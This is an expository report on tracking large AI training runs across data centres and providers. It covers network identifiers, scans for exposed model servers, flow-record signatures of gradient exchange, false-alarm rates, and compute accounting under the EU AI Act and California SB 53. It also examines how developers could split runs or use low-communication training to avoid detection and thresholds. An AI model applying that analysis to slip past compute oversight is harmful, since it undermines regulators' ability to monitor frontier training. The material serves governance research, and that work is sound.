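Timing the replies can locate the entry point fairly accurately, but it reveals little about where the model runs. If the machine in Warsaw answers a test packet in 2 ms, it must be within 200 km of the sender. But if the first word of the chatbot's answer takes 300 ms, the same calculation allows a distance of 30,000 km, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth. Location checks on chips avoid this problem because the chip's own key has to sign the reply.

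The rest of the route is in private records. The delivery network's operator knows the address in Frankfurt, and the cloud company knows who rented the servers there. The AI company may be the only one that knows about Sweden.

A large training run may have no public entry point. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* that centralised training can take place entirely within one data centre, or across a few linked by private lines, whereas inference for the public has to cross the internet. Their paper was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and expired in October 2025. The observation still holds, because BGP and traceroute can't reveal a private line that carries no public traffic.

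Low-communication training could run over ordinary internet connections, and each site would then need a reachable address. But a list of addresses wouldn't show which sites were exchanging weights. A tracker needs traffic measurements, such as flow records, to determine that.

### A scan for exposed model servers

A search by address can find computers running language models. Ollama, a free program for running these models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer by default, but some owners have opened theirs to the internet. SentinelLABS, a security research group, looked for these machines with Censys, a company that scans the internet. *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts over 293 days, in 130 countries and 4,032 autonomous systems. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

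Most of the hosts appeared only intermittently. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced 76% of the observations, while 36% appeared only once. Internet providers sometimes change their customers' addresses, so if the researchers counted each IP address as a host, some of the hosts seen once may be home computers already counted under another address. The number of actual machines could then be well below 175,108.

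The researchers also classified each host's network in two ways. When they sorted hosts by type of autonomous system, 56% were on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home broadband. When they used broader tiers, telecom and residential networks had 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate and attributes the difference to the difficulty of classifying networks. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from these figures how many of the servers were in people's homes.

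One scheme left 19% of hosts unlabelled (roughly 33,000), and the other left 16% (roughly 28,000). SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous. If anything, this understates the problem, because the labels on the other four-fifths give only a type of network. When a host is on a telecom company's network, only that company can look up which subscriber it belongs to. SentinelLABS doesn't say what share of hosts had operators it could name, but it must be far below 81%.

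The scan revealed much more about the software than about its owners, because Ollama lists its models on request. The most common models belonged to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. About 48% of hosts reported that their models could use tools, for example to run code. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model formats stored each parameter in 4 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model in that form takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card.

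These conditions favoured the method because the program responded to requests from anyone, and its responses showed what software it was. Commercial chatbots behind content delivery networks and training clusters on private networks don't expose their servers this way. Scans are therefore useful for finding small inference servers that their owners have left open, but they would miss most of the world's AI compute.

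### How networks keep track of things that move

An ordinary IP address both identifies a machine and tells routers where to find it. A laptop that moves to another network gets a new address, and its open connections break. Network engineers have developed several ways to separate identity from location:

- Mobile IP lets a device keep a permanent "home" address. Wherever the device connects, it registers its temporary address with a router on its home network, the home agent, which forwards its traffic.
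- The Locator/ID Separation Protocol (LISP) uses one set of addresses for machines and another for the routers that currently serve them. A router with a packet to deliver looks up the machine's identifier in a mapping system, then wraps the packet and sends it to the right router.
- The Host Identity Protocol (HIP) uses a public key as the machine's identity. The machine proves that it holds the matching private key, and tells the machines it is communicating with when its address changes.

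The IETF published its current standards-track specifications for Mobile IP (the version for the newer IPv6 addresses) in 2011, for HIP in 2015 and for LISP in 2022.

The table that links identifiers to locations would interest a tracker. The operator of a Mobile IP home agent, for instance, could log every network a device has used. Akhavain and Moussa (2025), in *AI Network for Training, Inference, and Agentic Interactions*, consider models that travel from one dataset to the next during training, where the data has sometimes moved too by the time the model arrives. They note that mobile phone networks have built-in ways to follow a moving device, which wired networks may lack. Their IETF draft expired in May 2026.

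A training run is harder to track than a phone because a run can be in several places at once. While paused, it is only a file, so no machine registers its location. If two teams load copies of the same checkpoint, both teams have an equal claim to its identifier.

### Identities for running software

Cloud companies have a related problem, because their programs constantly start and stop on different servers and an IP address is a poor way to recognise one. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each running program a name and a short-lived certificate to prove it. In the usual implementation:

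1. An agent on each server proves the server's identity to a central authority, for example with a document that the cloud company has signed.
2. When a program asks for an identity, the agent checks with the operating system which user started it and what software it is running.
3. If the details match an entry that the operator has registered, the authority signs a certificate with the program's name.
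4. The certificate expires, often after an hour, and the agent renews it for as long as the program runs.

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation, RATS, defines the roles involved when a machine has to prove its state to another party. An "attester" signs evidence about its hardware and software, a "verifier" compares the evidence with known good values, and a "relying party" acts on the result. If a GPU server were the attester, the chip's manufacturer might be the verifier and a regulator the relying party. The IETF published the architecture in January 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. Another IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), has worked since 2024 on ways for programs to prove their identities to each other across different organisations' systems.

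This comes fairly close to what a tracker needs, since it connects named software to a particular machine at a particular time. But SPIFFE uses "workload" for a single running program, and a training job on 10,000 GPUs may involve thousands of those. The operator also chooses the names, so a valid certificate could show that a program called "inference-7" was running on a certain server even if the program was training a model.

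### Steering requests by load

The IETF has also designed Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (CATS), a system for choosing among sites that offer the same service. *A Framework for Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (CATS)* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), an April draft that became an RFC (a permanent IETF publication) in October, describes two kinds of identifier. A service identifier covers every copy of a service, wherever it runs. A contact instance identifier belongs to one place that receives requests for the service.

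The system handles a request in the following way:

1. Agents at each site report how busy its computers are, and other agents report delays and congestion on the network.
2. A path selector uses these reports to choose a site, and possibly a specific contact instance there.
3. When a request arrives, a classifier recognises which service it is for. A forwarder at the edge of the network wraps the packets and sends them along the chosen path.
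4. A forwarder at the other end unwraps the packets and delivers them. Later packets from the same connection go to the same contact instance.

The framework doesn't specify how the selector should weigh the reports. It covers only a single service provider, so it has no procedure for a request that passes from one company to another. As with the chatbot in Sweden, the identifier leads to an entry point. This contact instance may be just a load balancer for other machines, and under the framework any steering beyond it is hidden from both clients and CATS.

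Reports about computing load also lose detail. *CATS Metrics Definition* (Kehan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Level 0 consists of raw readings, such as a GPU's utilisation, power consumption and output in tokens per second. Level 1 combines these into one value for each of four categories, such as computing or communication. Level 2 reduces everything to a single score from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. If a provider based the score on the share of its GPUs that were free, a site with 4 of 8 free and a site with 4,000 of 8,000 free would both score 5. That is enough to steer a request, but not to estimate how much compute a site has. Raw readings would be more useful to a tracker, but Kehan and colleagues think sharing them would scale badly.

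A network that used CATS would still generate useful records. Its operator could retrieve the active steering rules, the classification table and traffic counters from the forwarders at both ends of a path. Together with the sites' load reports, these would show how much of a service's traffic each site received. However, the counters are intended for troubleshooting, and the framework requires operators to log errors but does not require them to keep a history of steering decisions.

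CATS is meant to improve performance, and *Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (CATS) Problem Statement, Use Cases, and Requirements* (Yao, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) mentions response time, throughput and energy efficiency. The framework's privacy rules make outside tracking harder. Networks that use CATS must prevent machines along the route from learning which client uses which service, and the framework recommends encrypting the link between a request and its contact instance. These rules are sensible protections for users, but they leave only the provider with a clear view.

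The IETF's *Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (cats)* page lists the framework and the requirements as informational RFCs. The documents on metrics, data formats and operations were still drafts in November 2026.

### The Intelligence Delivery Network

A proposal from 2026 extends these ideas to AI models. Researchers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and several universities want an "Intelligence Delivery Network" (IDN) to do for models what content delivery networks do for web pages and video, placing them near users on cloud, regional and local machines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Delivery Network*, would have the network choose the plan $\pi$ for serving a request $Q$ that has the lowest cost

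$$J(\pi,Q)=\alpha T_{\mathrm{net}}+\beta T_{\mathrm{queue}}+\gamma T_{\mathrm{exec}}+\delta T_{\mathrm{state}}+\epsilon C_{\mathrm{load}}+\zeta P_{\mathrm{policy}}.$$

The four $T$ terms are the times for crossing the network, waiting in a queue, running the model, and moving or rebuilding stored data such as the earlier part of a conversation. $C_{\mathrm{load}}$ is a penalty for overloading a site, and $P_{\mathrm{policy}}$ is a penalty for privacy or trust problems. The Greek letters are weights that each operator sets.

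In an invented example, a user in Warsaw could use a machine in Warsaw or one in Frankfurt. All weights are 1 and there are no penalties:

| Time in ms | Warsaw | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | 25 |
| Queue | 400 | 50 |
| Running the model | 600 | 500 |
| Stored data | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,305 | 575 |

The network sends the user's request to Frankfurt, mostly because the data centre there has a shorter queue and already holds the conversation. A minute later the queues may be different, and the next user's request may go to Warsaw. In such a system, a tracker couldn't infer where the chips are from where the user is, and would need a record of each routing decision.

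*A Framework of Intelligence Delivery Network (IDN) for Deep Learning Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that would create a record called an execution receipt. A receipt can include the machine that served the request, the model version, an attestation from the machine, the routing decision and accounting information. The machines would also register profiles listing their accelerator type, memory, load and jurisdiction. Models and stored data would have location-independent names, which stay the same when the network copies them to another machine.

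A signed receipt would be far more useful than an IP address to somebody investigating a request. IDN allows for audits, since its purposes include compliance checks and incident response, but the AI provider would be auditing its own network. The draft assumes that one provider controls the whole system and that every signature traces back to its root key. A regulator would have to trust the provider or check the machines' attestations independently. Wang and colleagues assume instead that the machines belong to several organisations, each of which would keep its detailed readings private and share only summaries. They also note that attestation can show where a request ran but not that the answer is correct.

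IDN is still a proposal. The paper reports no prototype, and the draft leaves the protocols to later documents. Wang (2026) presented it at an IETF meeting in March, but the CATS group lists it as a related draft and has not adopted it. The current version expires in February 2027. IDN deals with inference, so it would produce no receipts for a training run.

### What an identifier for an AI job would need

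None of these systems gives a training run an identifier that a tracker could follow from site to site. Someone would have to issue one. The developer could easily name the run, but a tracker couldn't rely on that name alone. Providers could each name the jobs they host, but the two-site run projected by Palanciyan and colleagues would then have 124 names. A regulator could assign a number when a developer registers a run, much as a merchant ship gets a number that stays with its hull when the owner or flag changes. This would work only for developers who register their runs.

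The identifier also has to persist when a model is saved to a checkpoint and loaded again. Each saved copy would need to include the identifier in signed form, and the next cluster to load the copy would have to record it. If two teams continue from the same checkpoint, each branch needs its own identifier and a link to the shared parent. IDN's location-independent names would stay with a stored model wherever it went, but a model's weights change at every training step, so the sequence of checkpoints needs a name.

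If job identifiers are not tied to hardware, an operator could attach the identifier of a small declared job to a much larger one. To prevent this, a server would have to sign a statement listing the job's identifier, the chips it used and its start and end times. Attestation could make such statements credible on recent chips, but the signature would cover only the hardware and software, not the customer using them.

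| Identifier | Issuer | Stays the same after a move? | Tied to hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Registry, then network operator | Usually not | No |
| HIP identity | The machine itself | Yes | Only if the key can't leave the machine |
| SPIFFE name | The organisation that runs the software | Yes, if the new server can issue it | Through checks on the server |
| CATS service identifier | The service provider | Yes | No |
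| IDN name for a stored model | The AI provider | Yes | No, but receipts can include attestations |

Finally, somebody has to keep a dated record of where the job ran. An internet provider can identify which subscriber had an address last Tuesday only if it kept the log, and some governments require it to. The IETF's documents don't require compute providers to keep similar records, so that requirement would have to come from law or contracts. For Palanciyan and colleagues' three-site run, computing centres in three countries would each hold part of the record, and all of them would have to keep it for as long as an investigator might need it.

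## What traffic between data centres reveals

Even without a shared identifier for a job, a tracker can look for data centres that exchange data as they would during a training run. Network operators already record how much data passes between which addresses, to bill customers and fix faults. Whether training can be recognised in those records depends a good deal on who keeps them.

### What a flow record contains

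A flow is a series of packets with the same source and destination addresses, the same transport protocol and the same port numbers (which identify the program using the connection on each machine). A router or switch counts the packets and bytes in each flow, notes when the flow began and ended, and sends this summary to a collecting server. NetFlow, which the equipment maker Cisco introduced in the 1990s, is the best-known format, and IPFIX is the IETF standard that succeeded it. Records can have extra fields, such as the autonomous systems at each end, but they don't normally include the packets' contents.

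Busy routers usually examine only a sample of packets, perhaps 1 in 10,000, and multiply up. If a router samples one packet in $N$ and catches $c$ packets from a flow, it estimates the flow at $Nc$ packets, with a relative standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

Suppose one site sends 200 GB to another in packets of 1,500 bytes, and the router samples one packet in 10,000. The transfer takes about 133 million packets, of which the router records about 13,300, so the standard error of the estimated size is below 1%. An email of 100 packets has only a 1% chance of appearing in the records. Sampling therefore suits a tracker looking for training, which involves large transfers, even though it misses most small ones.

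Flow records are less useful for timing. A router typically closes a record when the flow has been silent for several seconds or has been open for a set period, such as a minute. If two sites exchange gradients every 10 seconds over a connection that stays open, a one-minute record merges six exchanges, and the traffic looks constant. Hourly bursts would still be easy to see.

Large transfers are also split into pieces. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 4 GB gradient that the communication software divides among four channels. Each channel normally counts as a separate flow with its own port number, and routers may send the flows along different parallel links. To find the total size of the exchange, the collector has to gather records from all the links and add them up by address.

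Anyone who runs a router or switch along the path can collect flow records, including the provider, the carrier (the telecom company that transports data between sites) or a tenant with its own equipment. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets remain visible (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*).

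A tunnel between sites hides more. Inam and colleagues used VXLAN, a common technique in which a switch at one site wraps each packet in another addressed to a switch at the other site. The network in between needs only the two switches' addresses. The outer packet also carries a number identifying the tenant's virtual network. The provider can use this number to tell tenants apart, but a carrier can't read it if the provider encrypts the tunnel. The carrier's records may then show that two data centres exchanged a large amount of data, but not whose data it was.

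### The rhythm of a synchronised run

An early study, *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel et al., 2024), measured the traffic from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, on machines connected by a single switch. Long quiet periods alternated with bursts, and in the busiest 5 milliseconds traffic reached more than 60 times its average rate. The study is now mostly of historical interest because the model is tiny by current standards and all the machines were in one place.

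*HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating data-centre networks, also describes the on-off pattern in language-model training. Bandwidth use between machines rises and falls periodically because training repeats the same sequence of steps. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as predictable even in its details, unlike ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable only overall. Engineers can therefore reserve network capacity for each exchange in advance.

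That regularity is enough for a provider to identify jobs inside its own data centres. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, did this on a platform whose customers keep the details of their jobs private. The switches copy the relevant parts of passing packets to a separate server, which records each flow's addresses, size, start time, duration and route through the switches. The software then takes four steps:

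1. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group, and merges groups that share a GPU.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic within a server never reaches a switch.
3. It measures the gaps between flows. Short gaps occur within a training step, and longer ones separate the steps.
4. It distinguishes exchanges of gradients from the data that passes between successive layers of a model. Flows of the latter kind are all about the same size, while gradient exchanges produce flows of various sizes.

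From one minute of records, the software found 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the cluster's users confirmed them. On another job with 1,024 GPUs, it reconstructed the timing to within 0.3% of the job's own logs. However, the software was sorting the GPUs of a training cluster into jobs, and all the traffic was inside one platform. Jiang and colleagues report no test of how often it would mistake other kinds of traffic for training.

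Inam and colleagues came closer to testing separate sites. They emulated a network of two data centres, using software in place of the routers and a round-trip delay of 22 milliseconds, and ran two jobs at once to fine-tune a language model with 82 million parameters. In one job, four machines averaged their gradients directly, exchanging about 312 MB per batch with 5 to 11 seconds between batches. In the other, four machines sent their gradients to a central server that returned updated weights. That job produced about 459 MB and took 9 to 18 seconds per batch.

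The 312 MB is probably the calculated size of the gradient, not a count of bytes sent over the network. At four bytes each, 82 million parameters take up 328 million bytes, or about 313 MB in the binary units that software often uses. The links between the sites carried about 800 megabits per second, so sending one gradient would take at least 3 seconds of each batch. The variation in batch times also shows that even a synchronised job is not perfectly regular when it shares a slow link.

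Bursts between real sites should be roughly equal in both directions, because each site sends its own update and receives one of the same size. The same sites should also keep exchanging traffic for days or weeks, apart from any that join or drop out. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, say that production systems commonly place copies of the model in different data centres. The machines at each site can combine their gradients locally before a smaller exchange between sites, which keeps most of the traffic off the long-distance link.

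Reinforcement learning split between sites can send much more data in one direction than the other, because the updated weights take up far more space than the text that comes back. A detector that required equal traffic in both directions would miss such a job.

### How much data two sites exchange

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, calculate the size of a gradient as the number of parameters $P$ times the number of bytes per value $s$. If two sites exchange gradients every $T$ seconds, the average rate in each direction, in bits per second, is

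$$R=\frac{8Ps}{T}.$$

At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 GB. The table compares an exchange every 10 seconds, as in ordinary data parallelism with 10-second steps, with one every 5,000 seconds, as in low-communication training with 500 local steps.

| | Every 10 seconds | Every 5,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per day | 8,640 | About 17 |
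| Average rate, each way | 160 Gbit/s | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| Data per day, each way | About 1,730 TB | About 3.5 TB |
| Share of a 400 Gbit/s link | 40% | 0.08% |

These figures assume that there are only two sites, that each has a full copy of the model and that nobody compresses the gradients. Storing each value in one byte would halve them. More sites would raise them. In a common arrangement where $k$ sites pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, each site sends

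$$\frac{2(k-1)}{k}\,Ps$$

bytes per exchange. With two sites this is 200 GB, as before, but with eight it is 350 GB.

Avesani and colleagues also warn that the traffic on the network differs from the size of the gradient. Packet headers add a few per cent, and lost packets can add much more. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated a 250 MB transfer between data centres that collided with local traffic at its destination. The network dropped about 91% of the packets, and the sender had to retransmit about 90% of the data. A flow record on the long-distance link would have shown nearly twice the true size of the update.

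The rates are also averages. At 0.32 Gbit/s, a site could send each update continuously until the next one was ready. If it instead sent the update at full speed over a 10 Gbit/s connection, the transfer would take 160 seconds and the line would then be free for over an hour. The daily total would be the same, but only the second method would produce an obvious regular pattern in the traffic.

### Backups, replication and other lookalikes

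A rate of 0.32 Gbit/s is ordinary for a business. A hypothetical company that stores 100 TB of data, changes 3.5% of it every day and copies the changes to a second site each night would send 3.5 TB a day, the same volume as the low-communication training run sends in one direction. A tracker who flagged every pair of sites with that much traffic would mostly find backups.

At 160 Gbit/s, the daily traffic equals 17 copies of the company's entire archive. Few organisations need to move that much data every day. But large cloud companies replicate enormous amounts of customer data between regions, and they are also among the most likely to train models across sites. High volume therefore narrows the list of candidates but doesn't show whether any of them is training a model or replicating data.

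Direction and timing are more useful than volume:

| Traffic between two sites | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Training with gradient exchange | Similar volumes both ways | Regular, day and night |
| Backup | Almost all one way | Often nightly |
| Database replication | Mostly one way, or both ways if both sites serve users | Follows users' activity |
| Copies of a training job's checkpoints | One way | Regular while the job runs |
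| Reinforcement learning split between sites | Weights one way, text the other | Depends on how often the weights change |

The fourth row is a difficult case because the example model's weights also take up 200 GB. A developer who trains at one site and backs up the weights elsewhere every 5,000 seconds would send exactly as much data as one site in the distributed run. The only difference is that the backup has no equal flow in the other direction. Two unrelated backups in opposite directions could also produce a two-way flow, but they would be unlikely to stay synchronised for weeks.

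### What a provider and a carrier can each see

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, expect distributed training to stand out to a provider. They argue that even if developers reduced communication by a factor of 1,000, copies of a frontier model would still exchange a large amount of data, at regular intervals that would form a recognisable pattern. They also say that a training run should not normally exchange data with the outside world, so a provider can be suspicious of any job that looks like training but communicates externally.

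In the example, a thousandfold reduction from 160 Gbit/s leaves 0.16 Gbit/s, or about 1.7 TB a day. A router would count that much data, but somebody would still have to recognise it as training. The claim about the outside world also seems too strong, because an ordinary training run may read its data from another site or save its checkpoints there. A provider that investigated every such job would trouble many customers needlessly.

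In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) says that monitoring internet traffic is likely to be ineffective and finds in simulations that large training runs on small sites are feasible.

Part of this disagreement comes from who is observing the traffic. Seferis and Fist have in mind a provider, which also has billing records and chip readings, so the traffic only has to confirm what those suggest. The provider has good grounds to ask questions if 200 GB leaves one tenant's servers every 83 minutes and an equal amount arrives, while the tenant's chips stay busy and their power readings suggest training.

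A carrier has only the traffic records, so it can't measure what the chips are doing, and the addresses may belong to a cloud company with thousands of tenants. If all the tenants share an encrypted tunnel that carries 400 Gbit/s, the low-communication run accounts for less than a thousandth of the traffic, and normal variation in the rest would hide it.

Carriers may have no flow records for the training runs with the most traffic, because those runs can use private lines. A company that leases out bare fibre has no router on the line to count packets, and one that leases out a fixed-capacity optical channel may know only the capacity. Carriers are more likely to handle internet traffic from low-communication training, which is harder to recognise.

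One advantage of a carrier is that it may have records of both ends of a connection. If a developer rents from two providers, each provider knows only its own tenant and the address at the other end. That address might belong to another data centre, a storage service or a relay. A carrier that serves both sites can see that they exchange data, unless something in between conceals it, but it would still need the providers' help to identify the tenants.

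The papers also consider different kinds of hardware. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that developers rent from them. A small site owned by its developer has no independent provider to compare traffic with chip use, so a regulator would depend on the carrier or on records of the chips themselves. Their analysis could therefore be right about rented clusters without covering privately owned sites.

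The observer's position doesn't explain the whole difference. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train while exchanging almost no data, for example by training separate parts of a model independently and combining them at the end. They were unsure whether low-communication methods would work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight GPUs each. Google DeepMind's later work with a 12-billion-parameter model weakens that doubt, although a model of that size is still well short of the frontier.

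Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of trying to recognise it. In their example, distributed training needs 13.1 megabytes per second between "pods" (groups of chips with fast internal connections), while inference needs only about 85 kilobytes per second. They propose a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbit/s) in each direction, which would allow inference but slow training about a hundredfold. At that rate, one exchange of the 200 GB gradient would take more than 18 days.

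The cap would also make ordinary operation difficult, since loading the large Llama model in Scher and Thiergart's example would take about 75 days. They would therefore allow occasional periods of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. They offer the limit only as a demonstration, based on rough guesses and the training methods of the time. It might suit sites under a treaty, where inspectors can check the cables, but it would hardly suit a commercial cloud whose customers pay for fast connections.

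### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector on real training traffic between distant data centres, with a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic. Without such a test, neither side of the argument has direct evidence of how well carriers could detect this training.

The closest experiments are on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. Shuvo and Hossain tried to tell two types of neural network apart from packet sizes, directions and timing. Their best classifier got all 23 test recordings right, and two others got 22. The test was small, though, and even a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 9% chance of getting all 23 right. The server and all the devices were also programs on a single PC, and every recording was of training. The experiment shows that encrypted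 updates can reveal the type of model, but it doesn't show that a detector could tell training from backups or video calls.

*FLARE* (2025) describes a similar attack on federated learning over wireless connections. It divides the traffic into windows of 250 to 300 seconds, which may be long enough for devices that send updates every few seconds. But if two data centres exchanged short bursts every 5,000 seconds, only about one window in 17 would contain the start of a burst. A detector for that kind of training would need to monitor the same pair of sites for days.

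As with workload classifiers, most flags can be false when training is rare, and this is a bigger problem for a carrier than for a provider. Suppose a carrier monitors 100,000 pairs of sites, ten of which are training a model together, and its detector finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The carrier would get about 1,000 false alarms, and only 1% of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. A provider with 200 large tenants, ten of them training across sites, would get only about two false alarms at the original 1% rate.

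Researchers could record the training half of the necessary data on existing equipment. *GeoPipe* (2025) reports a working system of 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centres, joined by links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km. The other half is harder to get because it would have to cover weeks of backups, replication and checkpoint copies from many companies, sampled as a carrier's routers would sample them. Those records are commercially sensitive even if they leave out the content of the traffic.

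## Adding up one training run across providers

A law about large training runs depends on the total amount of computing used to train a model. A tracker who suspects that two sites are training a model together still has to find out how much each contributed. Adding the amounts is easy for anyone who has all the records, but each provider has only its own, and every part of a divided run can fall below a threshold that the whole run exceeds. Seferis and Fist call it "compute structuring" when a developer deliberately keeps each part below the threshold, after the bank customers who split a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. A developer may also divide a run because no single provider has enough chips, and the tracker needs the total in that case too.

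### Two ways of counting

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, describes two ways to estimate the total compute $C$. The architecture-based method uses the number of parameters $P$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C\approx 6PD$$

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

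The hardware-based method uses the number of chips $N$, the time $L$ in seconds, each chip's peak speed $H$ and the utilisation $U$, which is the share of the peak speed that the job achieves:

$$C=N\times L\times H\times U$$

Training one model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. The developer can add up compute from different providers in the same way.

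The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They can diverge for several reasons:

- Utilisation in language-model training typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so chip-hours alone leave a threefold uncertainty.
- An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so anyone who uses the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run will get half the true figure.
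- Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those belong in $P$.
- The $6PD$ formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gave $4.06\times10^{25}$ FLOP and the formula $3.8\times10^{25}$.
- To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. A counter on the chip includes the repeated work, but the Commission says developers need not count it.

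Reinforcement learning can cause a larger gap, because the formula doesn't cover the text a model generates during training. Generating a token takes about $2P$ operations. If a model generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, assuming the answers are equally long. The total per training token is $10\times2P+6P=26P$, and $6PD$ would leave out more than three-quarters of it.

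Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design. With 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every half hour, so they suggest accepting average figures instead of a log for each chip. The hardware method also suits a tracker, because providers already record chip-hours.

### What counts towards the thresholds

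The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer (which the Act calls the "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. The developer's other duties include testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

California's threshold is $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer is covered as soon as it starts training, if it intends to use that much compute.

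| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data | Counts unless the data is public, even for samples the developer discards | The definition doesn't mention it |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Needn't count | The definition doesn't mention them |
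| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | The definition gives none |

The EU counts compute used to generate training data, so a site that only generates training text can add to the total for a run split across sites. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any separate models whose weights the developer merges into the final one.

A different company may carry out a later stage of training. Clifford Chance (2025) describes the Commission's test for modified models, which compares the compute used for the modification with a third of the original training compute. If the original model took $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, a company would exceed the threshold by using more than $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP on its changes. The company needs the original developer's compute figure to calculate this threshold.

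Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe a compute threshold as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, because compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Thresholds also need adjusting, and SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

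For now, both laws rely on developers to count their own compute. Erben and colleagues think a developer should notify the Commission when it commits chips to a run, days or at most two weeks before training starts. If training involves several providers, they think the developer should notify once it is reasonably certain that the total will exceed the threshold. A developer that has already planned the later stages would therefore have to notify before the last provider begins.

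### One run at three providers

Suppose a developer splits the run of $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP among three providers, which all run H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. Each chip then performs $0.4\times989\times10^{12}\approx3.96\times10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Provider | Compute | H100-hours | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP | 3.5 million | 50% |
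| B | $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.8 million | 40% |
| C | $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.1 million | 30% |
| Total | $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 8.4 million | 120% |

The developer has to notify the Commission, although no provider hosted more than half the threshold. The run reaches only 12% of the Californian threshold.

Even somebody with all three bills couldn't be sure whether the run exceeded the EU threshold. The 8.4 million hours amount to $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP at 20% utilisation and $1.8\times10^{25}$ at 60%. To narrow the range, the tracker needs readings from the chips or the developer's own figure.

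A developer whose honest best estimate was $9.3\times10^{24}$ would be within the Commission's 30% margin, since $9.3\times1.3\approx12.1$, and would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both kinds of estimate and comparing them. They would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. If this developer counted only provider A's chips, the hardware estimate would be $5\times10^{24}$ and the architecture estimate $1.2\times10^{25}$, which is 2.4 times as large. Honest estimates can differ by nearly as much. The comparison can therefore find gross errors, but it could easily fail to reveal that a provider was left out. It also can't catch a developer who falsifies both sets of figures.

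They also suggest inferring the compute from the finished model's performance, which works however many providers took part. But Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach the same performance falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that seems to have used three times the declared compute may therefore just have benefited from a year of better methods.

### Seferis and Fist's algorithms

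Seferis and Fist propose that providers look for divided runs themselves. Their method uses two algorithms. The first labels each job:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is for. If the answer is training, the algorithm labels it "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider looks up the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

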